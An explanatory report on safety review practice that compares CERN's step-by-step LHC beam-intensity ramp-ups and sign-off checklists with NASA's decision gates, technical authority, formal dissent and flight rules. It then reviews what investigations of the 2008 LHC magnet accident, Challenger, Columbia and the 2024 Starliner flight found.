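CERN's figures allow a fairly good estimate of how much time hold points take, which matters to anyone thinking of adding them to a training run. The table combines the proposals by Wiesner and colleagues for 2023 and 2024. It leaves out long faults, leftover commissioning work and "scrubbing", in which intense beams condition the inner surface of the beam pipe.

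| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum per step | 3 fills, 20 hours | 2 fills, 15 hours |
| Shortest possible step | 2.1 days | 1.6 days |
| Average step | 4.2 days | 2.5 days |
| Time to 1,200 bunches | 18 days | 10 days |
| Time to about 2,400 bunches | about 30 days | about 15 days |
| Checklists in the whole year | 11 | 17 |

The shortest possible time is based on 60 percent machine availability, 3 hours to prepare a new fill and 10 hours for the checklist. At that availability, 15 hours of stable beams take 25 hours. One change of fill and the checklist bring the total to 38 hours, or 1.6 days. For 20 hours of stable beams over three fills, the total is about 49 hours, or 2.1 days.

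The looser rules therefore saved about half a day per step, but the average fell by 1.7 days, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. In 2022 the LHC was restarting after a shutdown of more than three years, and faults and unfinished commissioning slowed it down. The crews completed the first two steps that year in 2.4 days each, close to the minimum, and then had more problems.

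Waiting for sign-off took about two and a half of the almost 30 days of the main ramp-up in 2022. The ramp-up had seven checklists, and the panel typically approved each one 8 to 10 hours after the last fill had ended. Running beam at each step takes more time than the sign-off, but it also produces some collisions for the experiments.

The total number of checklists rose from 11 to 17 because the LHC had to ramp up again several times, including after a technical stop and for a run with lead ions, and because some checklists covered periods of steady operation. The number for the main ramp-up fell from seven to five, so the higher total doesn't mean that CERN checked each step more thoroughly.

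### Relaxing the rules

In 2010, the first year of operation at high energy, CERN planned an internal review after the initial period with weak beams. The crews would then raise the stored energy to 1 or 2 megajoules, the most any comparable accelerator had stored, and stay there for four weeks. They could exceed 10 megajoules only after an external review. In 2011 the crews passed 100 megajoules in 11 steps over about nine weeks, and in 2012 they did so in seven steps over two weeks.

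After the next long shutdown, *Proposal for intensity increase checklist* (Wollmann, Zerlauth and Wenninger, 2015) went back to suggesting about 11 steps, this time for beams with a new, closer bunch spacing, and added that "the machine will tell". Experience with the earlier configuration was evidently less useful once the machine had changed.

The minutes of CERN's *234th Meeting of the Machine Protection Panel* (2023) record how the rules loosened after 2022. Wiesner proposed replacing the steps at 300, 600 and 900 bunches with two, at 400 and 900. Chiara Bracco, an expert on injection and the beam dump, asked whether enough experts would be available and requested fewer steps with more fills in each. Daniel Wollmann warned against increasing the stored energy too steeply. Jörg Wenninger suggested a single checklist for the first bunches and the 75-bunch step, to reduce the pressure on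 the teams. The panel agreed, provided all teams confirm verbally that they have no problems before the crew goes to 75 bunches.

Part of the reason for relaxing the rules was the experts' workload. The panel had some evidence that this was safe, since the beam had caused no damage during the 2022 ramp-up. However, a year without damage is weak evidence about rare failures. The 2024 plan then lowered the 900-bunch step to 800 bunches and added the full machine as a separate step.

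CERN uses a shorter procedure when normal operation has stopped for more than 48 hours. Without major changes to hardware or software, the crew runs one fill with two or three bunches and one with 400 for at least two hours, then returns to the previous intensity. After major changes, it adds a fill with about 50 bunches and, if the machine had been running with more than 2,000, another at half the maximum for about five hours. The 400-bunch fill is a familiar point of comparison that helps experts distinguish wrong settings from effects of high intensity. CERN's 2016 rules used 600 bunches for this purpose.

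The ramp-up for special runs can be shorter still. For a planned run at lower energy in 2024, Wenninger asked whether the crew could merge the 400- and 800-bunch steps. According to CERN's *252nd Meeting of the Machine Protection Panel* (2024), the panel kept the 400-bunch step for consistency but dropped the 800-bunch step because the beams would heat the equipment in the same way as those already in use. The crew could then go from 400 bunches to 1,200 and then 2,400 with only one checklist, after the 400-bunch fill.

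The plan for lead ions also became shorter in October 2025, when the panel endorsed a sequence without the step at about 250 bunches that had been part of the approach in 2023 and 2024.

### Running during a review

The machine sometimes stays in use while experts work through a checklist. In the 2024 ramp-up, operators could spend up to 24 hours of this waiting time studying the accelerator. For a low-energy proton run in 2023, CERN's *Meeting of the restricted Machine Protection Panel* (2023) allowed a second fill with 2,400 bunches while experts were still reviewing the first. The low-energy run never took place, but the 2024 plan also put the last checklist after the first fill with 2,400 bunches.

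In the 2023 case, the next fill would have stayed at the intensity the crew had just reached, because the experts still had to finish the earlier 400-bunch checklist before the crew could go higher. During normal operation, the experts complete another checklist about every eight weeks without stopping the machine.

### The last two years before the shutdown

CERN planned nearly the same steps for 2025 and 2026 as for 2024. CERN's *258th Machine Protection Panel Meeting (LHC)* (2025) lists the 2025 proposal on the panel's March agenda. According to CERN's *first beams*, the LHC reached 1,200 bunches on 19 May and was expected to reach the full 2,460 within the week. After an interruption that summer, a short ramp-up brought it back to its full collision rate on 19 July.

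The operators declared the first stable beams of 2026 on 7 March, with four bunches. CERN's *Intensity ramp-up in 2026* lists planned steps at about 75, 400, 800, 1,200, 1,800, 2,400 and 2,460 bunches. Solfaroli (2026) reports in *Accelerator Report: Excellent performance at the LHC* that the operators finished the ramp-up at the end of March and were then running with 1.8 × 10¹¹ protons per bunch.

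CERN also deliberately went beyond normal limits in small steps. The upgraded LHC will need about 30 percent more protons per bunch, and engineers wanted to find weak parts before the shutdown, while there was time to replace them. Kostoglou and colleagues describe a plan for two days of tests in May, in which the crew would first heat the equipment about 25 percent more than in normal operation and, if all went well, 40 percent more. The risk had to stay low because normal operation was due to resume afterwards. In the main tests in late June, just before the shutdown, a limited risk to a protective absorber was acceptable.

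The May tests set off several beam dumps, which the team traced to particles lost at the start of acceleration. Pressure also rose in several places but never reached an alarming level, according to CERN's *LHC High-Intensity Tests paving the way for HiLumi LHC* (2026). The team accelerated almost 2,000 intense bunches in a single beam, and normal operation resumed without problems.

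## How NASA's review gates, technical authority and flight control work

At CERN, most of the people who decide whether to raise the beam intensity work on the accelerator themselves. NASA relies more on named officials and separate chains of command. One official decides whether a project enters its next phase. Engineers, safety specialists and medical officers, all paid from outside the project, check its decisions along the way.

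The main rulebook is NPR 7120.5, which covers spacecraft, launch vehicles and their ground systems. NASA (2021) issued revision F with an expiry date of 3 August 2026. NASA (2024) updated the text through an interim directive, which it later extended to 31 January 2026 because revision G was still awaiting approval. The agency has also paused all changes to its directives while it reviews them. Directives already issued stay in effect, according to a notice in NASA's online library, so revision F probably still applies despite its expiry date.

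### Phases and decision points

A project begins with early studies, which NASA calls Pre-Phase A. In Phases A and B, the team develops the concept, the technology it needs and a preliminary design. Phase C covers the final design and the manufacture of parts, and Phase D covers assembly, testing and launch. The spacecraft carries out its mission in Phase E. In Phase F, the team shuts down the spacecraft and archives the data.

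Before each phase from A to F, a project goes through one or more technical reviews and then a review gate called a Key Decision Point, where an official decides whether the project may continue.

| Decision point | Main reviews before it | What the project should have shown |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mission Concept Review | The mission meets a need and is probably feasible |
| B | System Requirements Review, then Mission or System Definition Review | The overall design is credible and affordable |
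| C | Preliminary Design Review | The preliminary design meets the requirements, and the budget and schedule are adequate |
| D | Critical Design Review, System Integration Review | The project is on plan and ready for assembly and testing |
| E | Operational Readiness Review, then Flight or Mission Readiness Review | Spacecraft, ground systems and staff are ready for launch |
| F | Decommissioning Review | The team can end the mission safely and hand over its data |

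Approval normally starts the next phase immediately, except for Phase E, which begins only after engineers have checked the spacecraft in space.

A companion directive on systems engineering lists each review's entrance criteria, which set out what must be ready before it begins, and the success criteria for passing it. One to three months before the review, the project manager, the chair of the review board and the head of the NASA center in charge jointly judge whether the project will be ready. If they disagree, the official responsible for the gate decides. The review covers the technical approach, management, cost and schedule, other resources, the handling of risk and the project's fit with NASA's goals.

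### The Standing Review Board and the decision

A Standing Review Board, a panel of experts from outside the project, takes part in most major reviews, from the requirements review to the operational readiness review. Its members must follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. After each review, the board's chair and the project manager both brief the management councils that advise on the decision, so senior officials hear an outside assessment as well as the project's own.

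The board is less independent of the rest of NASA. The heads of the mission directorates, the divisions that run its projects, also organise and staff the review teams. Revision F gave them this job, which a separate assessment office used to do. Several other officials must approve or agree to the board, including the center director and, for the largest projects, the associate administrator, NASA's most senior civil servant. This makes it harder for a directorate to choose a friendly panel, but it still has a large say in who examines its work.

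The board advises the Decision Authority, who makes the decision. The Decision Authority is the associate administrator for the largest projects and the head of the mission directorate for the others. The head of the mission directorate can delegate some decisions to a center director. The Decision Authority records the outcome in a Decision Memorandum, and everyone with a supporting responsibility accepts a specific role by signing it.

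The memorandum also sets out what the project manager may change without further approval. NASA compares this part to a contract between the agency and the manager. If any signatory considers a departure from it significant, the parties must amend the memorandum. Approval at a gate therefore covers a specific plan within set limits, and a manager who wants to exceed them has to return for approval before the next gate.

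### Budgets at the gates

At point C, NASA commits itself to a cost and a schedule. For projects of $250 million or more, that cost and schedule are also the basis of its commitment to Congress and the White House budget office.

NASA expresses its confidence in these figures as a joint cost and schedule confidence level, which is the probability that a project will finish its remaining development work both within budget and on time. If a project had an 80 percent chance of meeting each target and the two were independent, the joint level would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. In practice, delays usually cost money, so a project that meets one target is more likely to meet the other, and the joint level would lie between 64 and 80 percent.

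At Key Decision Point C, directorates must normally plan projects above $250 million at a joint confidence level of 70 percent and fund them at a confidence level of at least 50 percent. The Decision Authority can accept lower figures but must give written reasons. If development costs exceed the commitment by 30 percent or more, the project needs a new baseline and usually a fresh review, and Congress must reauthorise it if it is above $250 million.

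It is hard to tell how much the gates help keep projects on budget. In *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator conceded that the agency does not always have a strong record on cost and schedule, and blamed both internal failings and outside pressures. One possible test is whether about seven in ten projects finish within both their cost and schedule limits, as they would if the estimates were accurate and NASA always budgeted at the 70 percent target.

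A comparison between projects that met every criterion at a gate and projects that went ahead despite missing one would be harder to interpret. Ambitious missions are more likely to miss a criterion and also more likely to run late for other reasons. Officials may also waive a criterion because they think the project is sound. A project that has received a new baseline can look punctual against the new dates while being years behind the old ones.

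### Scaling the rules

NASA sorts projects into three categories. A project belongs to Category 1 if it costs more than $2 billion over its lifetime, carries significant radioactive material or is for human spaceflight. Europa Clipper far exceeds the cost threshold. Projects costing between $365 million and $2 billion are in Category 2, as are cheaper ones with high priority. The rest are in Category 3. Priority reflects the project's importance, the amount of untested technology, the role of international partners and the spacecraft's risk class, a separate rating of how much risk of failure NASA will accept.

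The category determines who decides at each gate and which council oversees the project. A small crewed project gets the same senior attention as a very expensive robotic one, because scrutiny does not depend on cost alone.

Projects can also ask to adapt individual rules, and NASA expects them to do so. It calls this tailoring. A request must give reasons and assess the risk. The organisation that set the requirement generally decides, after consulting others with a substantial interest, and the project keeps the decision on file. NASA calls the permission a deviation if it comes before the requirement is formally fixed at the level where it will apply, and a waiver if it comes afterwards. If a rule does not apply to a project, an official closer to the work can confirm this without a waiver.

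Every project fills in a compliance matrix that lists the requirements of NPR 7120.5 and shows how the project meets each one or who approved an exception. An outsider with access to the matrix could quickly see where the project departs from standard practice. But exceptions that look reasonable individually can be risky in combination, and the matrix alone does not show how they interact.

Research and technology projects come under a separate directive, NPR 7120.8, which leaves more room for work whose outcome is uncertain. NASA lists the directive's current revision as valid until September 2028. Under the 2021 text of NPR 7120.5, research projects funded by a spaceflight project could choose between the two sets of rules or combine them, subject to approval. The stricter 2024 text requires a research project to follow the spaceflight rules if a spaceflight project directly funds it or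 depends on it, if it contains significant radioactive material, or if it costs more than $365 million and is meant to fly. The associate administrator can add others.

Whether a project must follow the stricter rules depends on how much money is at stake, how hazardous the hardware is and whether another mission relies on it, so an uncertain result does not exempt a project.

### Technical authority

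Technical authority is NASA's line of engineering, safety and health officials who are independent of a project's management and budget. The administrator formally delegates this authority down the line. NASA's chief engineer leads the engineering branch, the chief of safety and mission assurance leads safety, and the chief health and medical officer leads health. Each branch appoints people to work with individual programs and projects. For example, a project's chief engineer usually holds engineering authority for that project.

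These officials attend the project's control boards and take part in its daily work, so they can raise a problem before a formal review. But their pay comes from outside the project, so a project manager who dislikes their advice cannot cut their funding, and managers at their home center write their performance appraisals. The separation isn't complete, since the project manager must agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority.

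Technical authorities must formally agree to any decision that leaves a risk to safety or mission success, and they must base their agreement on technical merit. If people could be hurt, those who will take the risk, such as the astronauts on a crewed flight, must also consent, either themselves or through an official spokesperson together with their superiors. The responsible manager must also formally accept the risk.

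This comes close to a veto, but the project manager keeps overall responsibility. If a technical authority objects to a proposed action, the two sides take the dispute to successively higher levels, up to the administrator, who makes the final decision. NASA prefers them to settle it before anyone acts, but the manager may proceed "at risk" during the appeal if this seems best for the project, and must tell the next level of both chains. This rule prevents one objection from halting a project for weeks, but some steps could be irreversible by the time the appeal ends.

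### Formal dissent

People without technical authority can object too. NASA's rules describe three responses to a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. A dissent can be about any subject, including budgets and contracts.

If there is time, both sides of a disagreement write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified, so the manager who made the decision cannot suppress the objection. In urgent cases, they can present the same information orally and write it down later. A center director can also send a dissent directly to the top of the agency.

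Management must give the dissenter a written answer, which stays in the project's records. A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer or the process can appeal, if necessary all the way up to NASA's administrator. The rules forbid retaliation and call for open discussion, but they can't guarantee that a junior engineer will feel safe dissenting. NASA adopted technical authority after the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 and investigators criticised how the agency had handled engineers' concerns.

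### The 2026 reorganisation

In May 2026 NASA changed how the two chains relate. NASA (2026) announced that the mission directorates would report directly to the administrator and that the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also become chief engineer. The center directors still report to Kshatriya.

Isaacman argued that an associate administrator who no longer stands between the administrator and the directorates can give more objective advice, in keeping with the findings of the Columbia investigation. In the same letter, he ordered a review of how to strengthen the technical authorities while keeping them independent, and asked whether flight operations staff should have their own technical authority. But he also wanted the authorities to work towards the agency's goals with "rigorous impatience".

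The 2024 text makes the associate administrator the Decision Authority for programs and Category 1 projects. If that rule still applies under the new arrangement, the official who decides whether the largest projects proceed also leads the engineers who may object. An appeal could still reach the administrator, but it would pass through one fewer independent senior engineer first.

### Flight readiness

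As launch approaches, the focus of the reviews narrows from whether the project is worth its cost to whether the vehicle and team are ready. A Safety and Mission Success Review prepares the heads of engineering, safety and health to decide whether to agree to a launch. The Flight Readiness Review then examines the spacecraft, ground systems, staff and procedures together, and a Launch Readiness Review follows.

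The Artemis II flight readiness review ended on 12 March 2026. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) reports a "go" for a launch attempt on 1 April, provided that teams closed the remaining open work. In such a poll, each responsible person states whether their part is ready. According to KWBU (2026), the four astronauts took part remotely. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that Kshatriya asked for concerns or disagreements and that the participants then sat quietly for a while to give people time to speak. A pause like this makes dissent easier than a quick call for objections at the end of a long meeting, though people may still hesitate in front of senior managers.

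Reviews continue after launch. A Post-Launch Assessment Review checks whether the spacecraft is ready for its mission, and a Critical Events Readiness Review comes before a critical event in flight. After a crewed mission, reviewers must identify every anomaly and make sure someone is dealing with it.

### Mission control and flight rules

During a flight there may be no time for any of these councils, so NASA authorizes the flight director, who leads the team in mission control, to take any action needed for crew safety and mission success. Controllers at separate consoles watch systems such as propulsion, power and guidance, and specialists in back rooms support them. One controller, traditionally an astronaut, speaks to the crew. The mission management team handles larger questions when there is time to discuss them.

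Controllers log events and decisions as they happen. On missions that need staff around the clock, shifts overlap so that outgoing controllers can brief their replacements. Before critical steps, the flight director polls the controllers in turn, and each answers "go" or "no go".

NASA makes many of the hardest decisions before a mission by writing flight rules, which set out what controllers will do if a given fault occurs. Engineers, controllers and astronauts can argue about a rule for months, when nobody has to act within seconds. A rule typically names the signal, the condition that makes it serious and the response.

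The alarms during the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969 are a well-documented example. Shortly before the flight, trainers set off a computer alarm during a simulated landing. The guidance controller, Steve Bales, did not recognise it and called for an abort. The debriefing concluded that this was a mistake, because the computer was still guiding the lander properly. The flight director, Gene Kranz, told the team to work out the right response to every such alarm, and the engineer Jack Garman wrote a list.

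During the real descent, the lander's computer displayed alarm 1202, and the crew asked what it meant. The computer had more jobs than it could handle and was restarting, while keeping the most important ones. Under Garman's list, the landing could continue if the alarm did not keep repeating and the guidance still worked. Garman told Bales this over the voice loop. Bales saw that the guidance data were good and told Kranz the landing was "go". Charlie Duke, who was speaking to the crew, passed this on. The alarms came back several times, and the team applied the same test each time.

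The rule prevented an unnecessary abort, which would have been dangerous too. But the team had the rule only because a simulation had happened to reveal that it was missing. Flight rules are most useful for faults that somebody has foreseen, and simulations help find the others because trainers can surprise the controllers. One successful landing can't show how often the method works, and people remember such stories partly because they ended well.

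### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA's decision to fly Artemis II with the same type of heat shield that had come back damaged from Artemis I in 2022 tested most of these procedures. The shield is made of Avcoat, which is supposed to char and wear away gradually as it carries off heat, but on Artemis I charred material broke away in more than 100 places. NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports that engineers were considering both a different design and a different path through the atmosphere. It also lists melted separation bolts and 24 faults in the capsule's power distribution.

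Engineers took about 200 samples from the shield and carried out 121 heating tests. NASA attributes the damage to the capsule's return path, in which it dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then made its final descent. Between the two dips, the surface heating fell, but heat already inside the shield's Avcoat continued to produce gas. The material was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked the charred layer.

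Before the flight, NASA had simulated this path on the ground at much higher heating rates. The intense heat quickly formed a porous char that released the gas, so these seemingly more severe tests were less damaging than the milder heating in flight. Parts of the Artemis I shield that had been porous from the start went through the same flight without cracking, which is strong evidence for the explanation. Later side-by-side tests of porous and non-porous Avcoat also supported it.

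The Artemis II shield was already attached to its capsule. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, it was made even less porous than the first one so that the bonds between shield and capsule would be easier to test. Replacing it would have added a long delay to an already late program. The alternative was to shorten the climb between the two dips so that less gas could build up. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reports that laboratory tests supported this plan.

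In spring 2024, NASA set up an independent review team under Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director who sat on the agency's safety advisory panel. The team investigated for three months and agreed with NASA about the cause. Hill recalled in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* that two members at first opposed flying with the shield as built. They changed their minds after seeing the tests and talking to the engineers, and the team's conclusions were unanimous. On 5 December 2024, NASA (2024) announced that it would keep the shield and change the flight path.

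Some experts remained unconvinced, including the former astronaut Charles Camarda, who wanted NASA to test the new path without a crew first, according to Scientific American. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut and a member of Hill's team, thought NASA had done enough work to justify the flight. But in an interview reported by KQ2, he called the heat shield "deviant" and said NASA would not have wanted to give it to its astronauts. The two disagreed mainly about whether ground tests could replace a flight test. Camarda had a good argument, because ground tests had missed the problem before Artemis I. NASA could answer that it now understood why, and that improved equipment could reproduce the damage.

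Isaacman, who became administrator after the decision, reopened the discussion at a headquarters meeting that lasted more than three hours. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* quotes an account saying that he had already reviewed the data and that he accepted the decision at the start of the meeting. Critics were therefore heard, but the decision was not put to an open vote. Kshatriya, who invited dissent at the flight readiness review in March, was a senior official in the Moon program office when NASA made the original decision. The agency had outside reviewers, but many of the people at the later checks already had a stake in the outcome.

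The capsule landed safely on 10 April, with far less damage than in 2022. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* adds that no tiles had cracked, and in September *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74* (2026) still described the performance as very good. The crew's survival alone is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable, because even with a one in 50 chance of disaster, the flight would have gone well 98 times out of 100. The condition of the shield is better evidence, because NASA had predicted that the new path would reduce the damage, and it did.

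## What accident investigations found

Accident investigations have documented four cases especially well: the 2008 damage to the LHC, the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and the troubled 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule.

### The Large Hadron Collider, 2008

On 19 September 2008, nine days after protons first circulated in the LHC, engineers were raising the current in the magnets of one sector, an eighth of the ring. There was no beam in the machine. CERN (2008) traced the accident that followed to a faulty electrical connection between two magnets.

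The connection should have carried the current with almost no resistance. At about 9,000 amperes it began to heat, and in less than a second the voltage across it reached 1 volt, producing 9 kilowatts of heat. The power supply tripped and the protection system began to drain the circuit. Within another second, an electric arc burned through the vessel that held the magnets' liquid helium, and helium rushed into the insulating vacuum around the vessel. Relief discs opened but could not let the gas out fast enough, and the pressure pushed some magnets out of position and broke their anchors in the concrete floor. Soot spread along the beam pipes.

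CERN's director general, Robert Aymar, called the accident unforeseen, while the safety systems performed as expected, according to CERN's summary. Both statements can be true, because the designers had sized the relief discs for a much smaller leak. A 1998 risk analysis put the worst case at 2 kilograms of helium per second, but CERN's task force on the accident later estimated the actual flow at about 20 kilograms per second.

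The bad connection had also shown up in temperature records a few days before the accident, when sensors recorded a slight warming in that part of the sector at 7,000 amperes. Engineers later calculated that this warming took about 10.7 watts. Heat equals current squared times resistance, so the resistance was 10.7 / 7,000², or about 220 billionths of an ohm, roughly 600 times that of a good connection. The voltage at that current was only about 1.5 thousandths of a volt, far too small for the protection system to detect. The engineers had raised the current in steps, but nobody had checked the temperature records from the earlier step for this kind of fault. A hold point would have helped only if its checklist had included that check.

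CERN first expected to repair up to 29 magnets but eventually removed 53. It installed detectors that react to less than a thousandth of a volt, added larger relief openings and strengthened the anchors. Beams returned in November 2009. Further measurements had revealed other weak connections, so CERN ran the collider at 3.5 TeV per beam, half the design energy, from 2010. It raised the energy to 6.5 TeV only in 2015, after reinforcing more than 10,000 connections.

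### Challenger, 1986

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A pair of rubber O-rings should have sealed a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, but hot gas escaped through it. It was the coldest launch day of the shuttle program, and cold rubber springs back more slowly to fill a gap.

According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, NASA had followed its readiness procedure. Contractors certified their hardware in writing, project and program managers reviewed it, and the most senior officials held a final review about two weeks before launch. But the several inches of paperwork for this flight did not mention any problems with the O-rings.

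Some engineers had known about the problems for years. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened by up to 1.3 millimetres, although the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos of protest, which the head of the booster branch signed in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors discovered that hot gas had eroded an O-ring by 1.3 millimetres, but nobody reported this at the next top-level readiness review.

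In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second O-ring was not a reliable backup and changed the joint's official rating accordingly. The damage continued, and in July 1985 the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which should have prevented further flights until the problem was under control. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither of the two management levels above him knew of the constraint or the waivers.

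On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, learned that the temperature would fall well below freezing overnight. They held a first teleconference with NASA at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, thought Thiokol wanted a delay, while Stanley Reinartz, another NASA manager, heard only questions that needed study. Lovingood suggested alerting the program manager, but Reinartz decided against it.

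In a second call, at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA officials objected that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. According to the Online Ethics Center, its head of engineering, Bob Lund, had agreed with the engineers but changed his position under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's own management. The company then called the evidence on temperature inconclusive and recommended a launch, although its engineers still objected. Nobody from NASA's safety organisation took part. The officials who gave final approval didn't hear of the dispute, and Marshall's director said afterwards that the reporting chain had not required him to tell them.

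NASA's managers had some reason to find the data weak. Thiokol's engineers concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, one of which was in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed the link with temperature. All four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F (18°C) had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature were irrelevant, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about one in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, but the engineers had a much stronger case than their charts showed.

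### Vaughan's account

The commission blamed poor communication and a structure that let safety problems bypass senior managers. It thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if those managers had known all the facts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the managers at Marshall had come to regard the damage as normal through a series of official decisions, a process she called the normalization of deviance. They did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives or break the rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* presents her conclusions alongside other views of the disaster.

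The same five steps recurred. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, the organisation formally acknowledged a higher risk, engineers studied the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, engineers came to expect the damage and judged later damage against a lower standard. A waiver, one of the official ways to accept a risk, left a record but also made a departure from the design look settled.

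Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, identified the mistake in one of these studies. Hot gas had eroded a ring to about a third of the depth at which tests showed it would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so its presence meant they did not understand the joint.

Vaughan and the commission agree on most of the events but imply different remedies. Better reporting would expose a danger that managers recognised and hid, but managers who sincerely thought the danger acceptable would see nothing to report, and somebody from outside would have to question their standard. The commission's own evidence supports Vaughan, because testimony and letters from the time show that Marshall's project managers believed they had ample margin. But her account explains the waivers better than it explains the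 evening before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers clearly did not regard the risk as normal.

NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a separate safety office at headquarters. Shuttle flights resumed in September 1988.

### Columbia, 2003

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam more than half a metre long broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at over 640 kilometres per hour, according to a case study for NASA engineers (NASA, 2011). It broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

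The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) reports that the original design rules did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed any foam. The tank nevertheless shed foam on more than 80 percent of the flights with available images, and NASA came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam struck a booster after breaking off the same part of the tank as the foam that later hit Columbia. At the next readiness review, NASA accepted the foam loss and cleared the following flight.

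Analysts saw the strike on Columbia on film the day after launch, and one of them asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Spaceflight Now, which published the board's account of the flight, counts this as the first of three requests and mentions at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The head of the mission management team asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody, and let the matter drop. The engineers assessing the damage could not show that the pictures were necessary without first having them. The management team met only five times in 16 days, although the rules required daily meetings.

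According to Furniss, the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress before the board's report came out that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. An analysis for the board later concluded that another shuttle might have reached the crew in time if NASA had recognised the damage within the first few days, but the rescue would have been risky, with very little time to spare. By refusing the requests, NASA lost a chance to save the crew, though it is uncertain how good that chance was.

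The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the shuttle program's management as much a cause of the accident as the foam. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), it found that the program's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when the tools for a fuller assessment were available. The program manager was responsible for budget and schedule but could also approve departures from technical requirements, so he had to settle conflicts between the two while under pressure to launch.

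The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements, decide on every waiver, and determine what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's current system keeps the separate funding but leaves the project manager in charge of the project. After Columbia, NASA also inspected each shuttle's heat shield in orbit and prepared a rescue plan for each flight. The first flight after the accident, in July 2005, again shed a large piece of foam, and NASA waited another year before the next launch.

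### Starliner, 2024

Boeing built the Starliner capsule under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It launched on 5 June 2024 with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a test flight of about a week. During the approach to the station, five of its 28 thrusters failed, according to Payload, and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. Mission control and the crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked.

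NASA (2026) released the findings of an independent investigation on 19 February 2026. Thrusters had already failed on both earlier test flights, which carried no crew, and tests before the first flight had suggested that the thrusters might overheat. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. Earlier investigations had often addressed the immediate fault or accepted an anomaly as unexplained. The capsule also lacked some of the required backup for leaving orbit. SpaceQ (2026) notes that this flaw dated from early development, but that the teams found it only while preparing for the crewed launch.

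The investigators named three root causes, all of them organisational:

- NASA had left so much to Boeing that it did not know the capsule well enough to judge its safety.
- Boeing had not made sure that the thrusters would stay within the conditions for which it had qualified them.
- NASA's Commercial Crew Program wanted two companies able to fly astronauts, and took greater risks to keep Boeing as the second.

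For 41 months of a five-year period, the program was also within six months of a planned launch date, which wore staff down and left little time for long investigations.

Some of the most serious findings come from 66 interviews about the weeks when NASA was deciding whether the crew could return in the docked Starliner. People described shouting in meetings, unclear responsibilities and a feeling that they had to prove the capsule unsafe. One told investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed", according to Spaceflight Now. Technical authority had given people a formal right to object for almost two decades by then, but not everyone used it.

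Yet the critics of a crewed return got their way. Boeing's managers were convinced the capsule was safe, but NASA brought it back empty in September 2024. Another thruster failed on the way down, and if its only remaining backup had failed too, any crew would have died. The astronauts returned later in a SpaceX capsule, after 286 days in space. The investigators also praised the decision to dock, because backing away could have made the thruster problems worse. The process therefore led to the cautious decision when it mattered most, but it considerably damaged trust between the people involved.

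### The delay in calling it a mishap

Type A is NASA's most serious mishap category and requires an independent investigation. It covers damage of $2 million or more and unexpected loss of controlled flight, as well as the loss of a crew. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, put the cost of Starliner's problems at about 100 times the $2 million threshold. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) adds that Isaacman did not mean to equate the flight with the shuttle disasters.

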